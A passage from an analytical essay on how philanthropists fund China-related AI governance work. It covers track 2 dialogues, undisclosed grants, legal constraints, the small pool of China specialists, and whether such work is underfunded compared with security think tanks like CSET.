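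Other funders have paid for unofficial ("track 2") dialogues, usually in small amounts. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* lists $100,000 for the Brookings Institution's US-China talks on AI and €115,000 for a session on AI and biology. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, also arranged $300,000 for the Carnegie Endowment's work on US-China AI competition, including track 2 meetings. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 over 2025 and 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the meetings that produced the Beijing red lines. The Future of Life Institute supported a dialogue on military AI among Americans, Chinese and Europeans, through a programme whose grants were likely to be $100,000 to $500,000 each, according to its *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*.

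Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give $1 million to $4 million a year to all backchannel diplomacy involving the United States, including talks about nuclear weapons. By comparison, CSET's founding grant came to $11 million a year. Founders Pledge calls backchannel diplomacy one of the most underfunded areas in catastrophic risk, but it is also one of the largest funders of this work and is asking for donations to support it.

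Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth nearly $1.2 million, mostly for testing models and coordinating AI policy groups. None was for work on China, but that may only be because Founders Pledge treats conflict between great powers as a separate programme.

### What the public records leave out

Some donors give privately. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, runs a fund that supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Its *Frontier AI Fund* offers people considering gifts of more than $100,000 a report on where the money went. Longview directed over $50 million in 2025 across all its work, including some for talks between Americans and Chinese about AI and arms control. Coefficient Giving also passes proposals to more than twenty other philanthropists. A few private gifts of ordinary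 size could easily double the publicly visible total for China work.

Grants for China work may also be more likely than other grants to go undisclosed. A Chinese researcher could have good reasons not to appear in an American foundation's database, and an organiser of unofficial talks might want to keep participants' names out of the news. Nobody outside these funds can tell how often grants are kept private for such reasons.

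The law limits what funders can do inside China. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can recommend grants to charities in any country except those considered adversarial to the United States. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* accepts applications from everywhere but requires extra checks on organisations that American law does not recognise as charities. A Chinese law in force since 2017 requires foreign nonprofits to find an official sponsor and register with the police before they open an office. American foundations can still support some work. The Ford Foundation's *For a series of Track II dialogues and research projects* (2021) records a $209,000 grant for unofficial US-China talks and lists China among the places that benefit.

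Governments spend far more on understanding China than any of these donors do. CIA director William Burns wrote in 2024 that his agency had more than doubled the share of its budget devoted to China in two years. The US government also pays for students to learn languages it considers important, through programmes such as the Boren Awards. Philanthropists outside AI safety contribute too. The Penn Project on the Future of U.S.-China Relations used a 2023 grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York to support 31 young specialists, and a renewal will pay for three more groups.

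This spending helps explain how a funder could give little to China studies and still get some knowledge of China. Hannas learned the field at public expense before CSET hired him. Analysts who stay in government are less useful to outside strategists, because they can't publish most of what they know.

### The supply of specialists

The number of people available limits what funders can pay for. 80,000 Hours estimated that around 100 people worldwide were working to improve China-Western coordination on AI governance in 2021. It guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worked full-time on AI governance and that less than a tenth of them were trying to improve that coordination, and it calls all these figures rough. The estimate is still on a page that 80,000 Hours has since updated with events from 2025.

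Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 500 people worked at organisations doing non-technical AI safety, up from about 100 in 2022. It did not count those working on China separately, and it covers a different group from 80,000 Hours' estimate, so the increase is little help in judging whether 80,000 Hours' figure is now too low. Neither estimate measures China expertise directly. Someone who arranges meetings in Beijing may read no Chinese, and a CSET analyst who reads Chinese chip documents all day may do nothing to improve coordination.

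Demand for China specialists used to be modest. In 2018, 80,000 Hours added them to its priority careers in *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*. It guessed that the effective altruism movement needed at least ten people who had spent three years or more studying the relevant topics or living in China, about four of them working on AI. It thought 30 or more people would have to try the path to produce that many. Organisations were struggling to find anyone who knew both China and the movement's way of thinking about global problems, and the second requirement excluded most people who already knew China well.

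Language training is slow but fairly cheap. The guide's author, who learned Chinese in China, estimated that full-time study takes 6 to 18 months to reach conversational fluency and at least several years to reach the standard of written business Chinese. A university course in Beijing cost $300 to $500 a month, and living expenses were about $1,200 a month. At those prices, Open Philanthropy's $1.04 million for Carnegie would have paid for more than fifty years of language study. More funding would not shorten the several years a beginner needs before they can read a Party document carefully.

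Politics also makes the career less attractive. Toner has suggested that long stays in China, or close contact with Chinese nationals, could make it harder to get an American security clearance. Specialists may therefore lose access to government jobs because of the experience that would make them good at those jobs. Beijing's 2021 sanctions on the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on China, stopped its researchers from travelling to China. Chinese citizens who study abroad for more than six months may become ineligible for some public-sector posts at home.

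There is little good evidence on which skills AI governance employers lack. In informal interviews in 2023, people working in AI governance mostly mentioned shortages of engineers, hardware and security specialists, skilled communicators and people with policy experience. China expertise was not among the main shortages. In a more recent survey, participants at a meeting on existential risk broadly agreed that a shortage of talent was holding AI safety back. They most wanted more investment in advocacy, policy and governance, and campaigns aimed at companies. Both groups were small, and neither consisted only of employers. Respondents may not have thought of China expertise as a separate skill, or may have known too little about the work to notice a shortage.

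### Whether China work is underfunded

Some valuable work is cheap, so a field can receive a small share of the money without being underfunded. Funders would have reason to give more if the extra money produced knowledge that strategists could use and would not otherwise get.

The case for general security institutions is that they remain useful when the strategy changes. A think tank that understands chips and intelligence and can brief Congress will be useful whether Washington tightens export controls, negotiates a treaty or does neither. It can also supply officials, as when Ben Buchanan, one of CSET's founding fellows, later became President Biden's special adviser on AI. These institutions have also produced a fair amount of work on China, including CSET's survey of Chinese research on general AI and the Center for a New American Security's estimate of chip smuggling.

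However, these institutions answer questions from officials in Washington, who ask mostly about chips, investment and weapons. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that think tanks concerned with security competition dominate American AI policy, and that their government contracts and donors with defence ties keep them focused on America's technological lead. The criticism fits CSET less well than it fits others, because CSET's largest donor created it partly to counter that focus. But even a think tank that is wary of arms races may do little work on how the Party leadership makes decisions if officials seldom ask for it. Schneider and Prasad found very few specialists on that subject.

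Cost is a poor reason to leave such gaps. Ten projects the size of Sheehan's, at $260,000 a year each, would cost a funder less than a quarter of what CSET's founding grant cost each year. Finding ten people able to lead such projects would be harder than funding them.

Coefficient Giving could do more to encourage people who work on China to apply. Its call for AI governance proposals, which closed in January 2026, covered six subjects, including international governance and, within that, cooperation among "key state actors", but none was specifically about China. Coefficient Giving expected its AI governance funding to keep growing in 2026 and planned to spend more staff time looking for important gaps itself, instead of waiting for applications.

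Funders have paid for a good deal of China analysis inside security institutions, but their visible spending on studying Chinese politics, or training people to study it, is much smaller. Security institutions can't easily fill that gap by hiring, because they would be hiring from the same small group of specialists. The Future of Life Institute's fellowships were meant to increase the number of specialists, and anyone who would have applied this autumn will now start later or choose another subject.
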